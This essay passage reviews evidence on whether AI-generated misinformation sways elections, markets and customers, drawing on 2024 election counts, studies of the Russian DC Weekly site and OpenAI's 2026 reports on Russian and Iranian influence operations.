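Simon and Altay (2025) make the sceptics' case in most detail in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that even if people used AI only to produce misinformation, the material would still have to reach voters and hold their attention before it could influence them. They call this the main bottleneck. Voters already see more messages during an election than they can take in, and a language model adds more without giving them more time to read.

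They also think that most worries about AI focus on the supply of misinformation and neglect the demand for it. The people who consume the most misinformation tend to seek it out, and the internet already had plenty for them before ChatGPT. These readers don't need high quality either, and will accept an old photograph with a false caption if it supports what they already believe. For everyone else, the source matters more than the picture quality, so a shaky phone video shared by the BBC has more influence than a flawless one from a stranger.

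Persuasion is hard even for campaigns that can afford to buy attention. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 review by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments comparing voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it hadn't. The average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. This is strong evidence about open campaigning in a country where most voters have a party and both sides spend heavily, but weaker evidence about lies concerning a person or company the audience knows little about.

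### The elections of 2024

Simon had argued since 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, and counts from the 2024 elections mostly supported him. In India, researchers found fewer than two dozen AI-made items among 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. In the United States, about 6% of the examples of election misinformation that the News Literacy Project collected involved AI. Logically Facts, part of Jain's own company, reported that 1.35% of its 1,695 fact-checks, or about 23, involved AI misinformation.

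These counts include only material that someone recognised as AI-made. People can often spot a fake video, but a complaint reworded by a language model looks like any other complaint. The counts therefore show that deepfakes were rare, but they show much less about the cheap text that Jain's argument depends on.

Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones. They argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the results would have differed noticeably from the polls. That reasoning works for large effects, but a shift of half a point could decide a close election and still fall within normal polling error.

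In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and judged whether its maker meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a copy of his own voice to speak to voters. The essay first said that most of the uses weren't deceptive, but they later corrected this to half, or 39 of 74 if four financial scams are excluded.

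They then estimated that making any of the deceptive fakes without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. An impersonator could have recorded the robocall in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary.

A few hundred dollars per fake is trivial for a political party or a government, but the amateur in Jain's argument, who has $1,000 to spend, could afford perhaps three. The estimate also covers only single items, while AI saves the most in campaigns that need thousands of different posts. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that cheaper production doesn't make distribution cheaper, so the extra posts compete for the same readers.

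### What operators gain from AI

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) reply in *Generative Propaganda* that distribution can also be bought. They interviewed 72 people, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants, in Taiwan and India around both countries' 2024 elections. Campaigns got past the limits on distribution by hiring influencers, paying content farms for posts and messaging people directly on encrypted apps.

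Their interviewees agreed with the sceptics that deceptive deepfakes of politicians were uncommon. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they feared prosecution or losing future clients. Indian fact-checkers said people used one voice-copying service less after it introduced a fee of $1 a month, because paying linked them to an identifiable account. Fear of exposure seems to have deterred them more than the price. Foreign operators and owners of disposable accounts, who would normally be behind a covert attack on a company, have much less to fear.

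AI helped operators most with variety and languages. One Indian influencer said fact-checkers notice when many accounts post the same caption, and ChatGPT supplied enough different captions to avoid this. The operators still paid people to post them. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to traditional ones had long helped researchers spot foreign accounts, but AI now corrects these mistakes. Ethan Tu, who founded Taiwan AI Labs, described suspicious accounts that argued in fluent Chinese on a Taiwanese forum while also arguing in fluent English about American politics.

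This is good evidence of how people use the tools, and it supports Jain's view that small teams can do more, but it isn't evidence of harm to an audience. Most of the interviewees were experts, and the researchers didn't interview any creators in Taiwan or measure what readers believed.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a separate study led from Clemson University, comes closer to measuring what AI changed. It examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site's operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when they began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one that described an article's tone towards NATO and the American government as cynical.

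The researchers collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its busier period beforehand. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, because the operators could now slant neutral reports from mainstream outlets however they wanted. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so something else may have changed at the same time.

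To test the articles' quality, they showed 880 American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Reading an article made people noticeably more likely to agree with its main claim, whichever period it came from. The AI-assisted articles were very slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible. AI gave the operators more articles without noticeably changing the quality of each one.

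The operation used most of these articles to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that it could carry a few invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated one of those stories, which claimed that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Simon and Altay doubt that AI can do much to make a source seem trustworthy. The DC Weekly case suggests that it might help by filling a site with ordinary news, although the readers in the experiment saw no improvement.

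### Articles and conversations

The people in that experiment had to read what the researchers gave them, so getting their attention wasn't a problem. The same is true of experiments with chatbots, where AI has looked most persuasive. Simon and Altay review several in which a conversation with a language model changed people's minds. In 2024 Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories this way, and experiments published in 2025 reduced worries about the HPV vaccine and prejudice towards undocumented immigrants.

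All of these moved people towards views the researchers considered accurate or desirable. When Costello's team tried the method on a true conspiracy, the CIA's covert MK Ultra programme, belief in it did not fall. This suggests that the models persuade partly by supplying good evidence, which would make them less useful to liars. But a model can also support a false conclusion with selected true facts, and Simon and Altay treat the question as open.

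Chen and colleagues (2025) found that AI can match human persuaders when people have to pay attention. They concluded that traditional campaigning was still easier to scale outside the laboratory, because getting people into a conversation with a model costs money. Models newer than those they tested may argue better, but would still need willing listeners. Operators might avoid the cost of starting conversations by joining existing ones. Cyabra found that recent fake accounts reply to journalists and influencers, which suggests that some operators are trying this.

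### Reach in 2025 and 2026

AI-made falsehoods are no longer rare, at least in Britain. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes a "step change in volume" that year, and by October 2026 AI-made material was nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked (*What's the harm?*, 2026). The comparison with Logically Facts' 1.35% in 2024 is rough, because fact-checkers choose what to check and the two organisations cover different countries. Still, sceptics can no longer rely on the low counts of 2024. Linzer and Harper had already warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025) against treating the 2024 result as a sign of stability.

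More material doesn't necessarily mean proportionately more harm. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The charity and the University of Westminster assessed 46 of them (41%) as having substantial potential to cause or contribute to specific harms such as violence, financial loss or damage to health, and the other 66 as having little or none.

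The researchers assessed risk and didn't count injuries or losses. Their sample isn't representative of everything in circulation, and it includes false answers from chatbots that may have been unintentional. The report does show that AI-made falsehoods can attract a large audience, which Simon and Altay had considered the hardest part.

Two influence operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 show how operators find such an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one run by Russians in Latin America and one run from Iran. OpenAI rates the impact of each operation it finds from 1 to 6, and few had scored above 2. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

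The Russians apparently controlled a research centre with an invented head named Mia Clark. It employed real people in Latin America, who wrote much of its material themselves and seem not to have known whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording of a supposed water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. The government had to deny it, which shows that the rumour reached officials but not how many residents believed it.

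The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, the kind of work AI makes cheapest, but hardly anyone responded to them.

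Both operations did better when they borrowed other people's audience or credibility than when they posted in bulk. That supports the sceptics on what limits such operations, and Daepp and colleagues on how operators get around that limit. Borrowing isn't always expensive. A research centre with paid staff costs far more than Jain's $1,000, but an amateur could invent a journalist and write to editors. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

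Using a commercial chatbot can also expose the people behind a campaign. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to prepare updates for their bosses, and that those updates helped reveal who was behind campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

### Share prices, customers and deposits

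Nearly all of this evidence is about politics, but Jain's later argument is about brands and share prices. An election campaign has to change the choices of many people with strong loyalties, and the change has to last until they vote. A short seller needs a few investors to sell within the next hour, and those investors don't have to believe the story as long as they expect others to sell because of it. The average effect of zero in Kalla and Broockman's review therefore doesn't show that a short seller's attack would fail.

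Investors have a reason to check a story before selling on it, because they lose money if it is false. Anyone who recognises the lie can also profit by buying at the lower price. These defences should work best for large companies, whose shares many people watch. The share price of a small company with few regular traders is easier to move.

Daepp and colleagues recount that in 2023 an AI-made image of an explosion at the Pentagon set off a stock market sell-off, and that prices soon recovered. A brief fall does little harm to shareholders who keep their shares, but a short seller can profit from it. The case shows that a single fake can move prices briefly. It doesn't show the effect of the kind of campaign Jain describes, in which many accounts attack one company.

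Economists usually measure such effects with an event study. They estimate how a share price normally moves with the market and subtract that from its actual move. If a share usually falls 1.2% when the market falls 1%, but falls 3.2% on such a day when a false story appears, the unexplained drop is two percentage points. The method suits a fake press release that appears on an otherwise quiet day. It would be much less useful in Jain's outage example, where the company's service really had failed.

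Customers are probably harder to influence than investors. Simon and Altay cite a review of brand advertising in which spending 1% more raised short-term sales by about 0.12% on average. Advertisers get these modest results even though they pay for their space and use their own names. Attacks may have more effect, since a warning that a product is dangerous gives people more reason to act than an advertisement does, but this average doesn't support the idea that a small budget easily damages a brand.

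Bank deposits could be more vulnerable. If enough customers withdraw their money because of a rumour, even a sound bank can run short of cash, so a customer who doubts the rumour may still withdraw before the others do. Actual withdrawals would be better evidence than surveys in which customers say they would move their money after seeing a fake post, because those customers are predicting their own behaviour in a situation they haven't faced.

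The same caution applies to the figures that companies in this business publish. Neither Blackbird.AI's survey of organisations nor Jain's count of messages about the outage estimates damage.

There is better evidence that industries have become targets. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI was reporting on an attack against its own industry, but it could see what the operators had asked ChatGPT to write. The operators apparently wanted to influence American policy, whereas Jain describes stock market fraud.

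### Volume, targeting and persistence

Jain and the sceptics disagree about whether a cheap campaign can overcome people's limited attention by posting more, targeting its audience better or running longer.

Large volumes of political messages have rarely changed votes. In one experiment that Simon and Altay discuss, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The effect was minimal, even though the total came to about 1.3 billion views, some 6,000 times as many as the NATO centre's researchers bought for €130. But volume can do harm without persuading anyone directly. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared it to an attack that overloads a website, because it crowds out other discussion. It can also mislead people about what others think. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people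 were more likely to believe that posts showed a real consensus when AI had reworded them than when they were identical copies. Simon and Altay reply that most people get their news from a few sources they trust, which such posts rarely reach.

The evidence on targeting is mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were, on average, no more persuasive than its general ones. Effects tend to be larger in studies where participants rate how persuasive a message seems than in studies that measure whether they changed their minds. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (2025) cites another large study in which matching messages to readers' personalities made them more persuasive, and calls the overall evidence inconclusive. Even a perfectly tailored message has to reach the right person,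 and AI doesn't lower the price of an advertisement.

Jain's argument is strongest on persistence. Repeating a claim to the same people has limited effect, especially if they distrust the source, but an attacker can also try different claims until one succeeds. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of spreading widely. Ten attempts would give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred about 63%. The average attempt would still achieve almost nothing, as the sceptics' experiments suggest. Daepp and colleagues describe content farms using AI to test more messages and see which ones attract attention.

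The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but platforms remove accounts and audiences become wary, so later attempts may be less likely to succeed. It also depends on the 1% figure, which is invented. To estimate the real figure, researchers would have to count the campaigns that nobody noticed as well as those that made the news. OpenAI's ratings are a start because they include failures. Most of the operations it has caught scored only 1 or 2.
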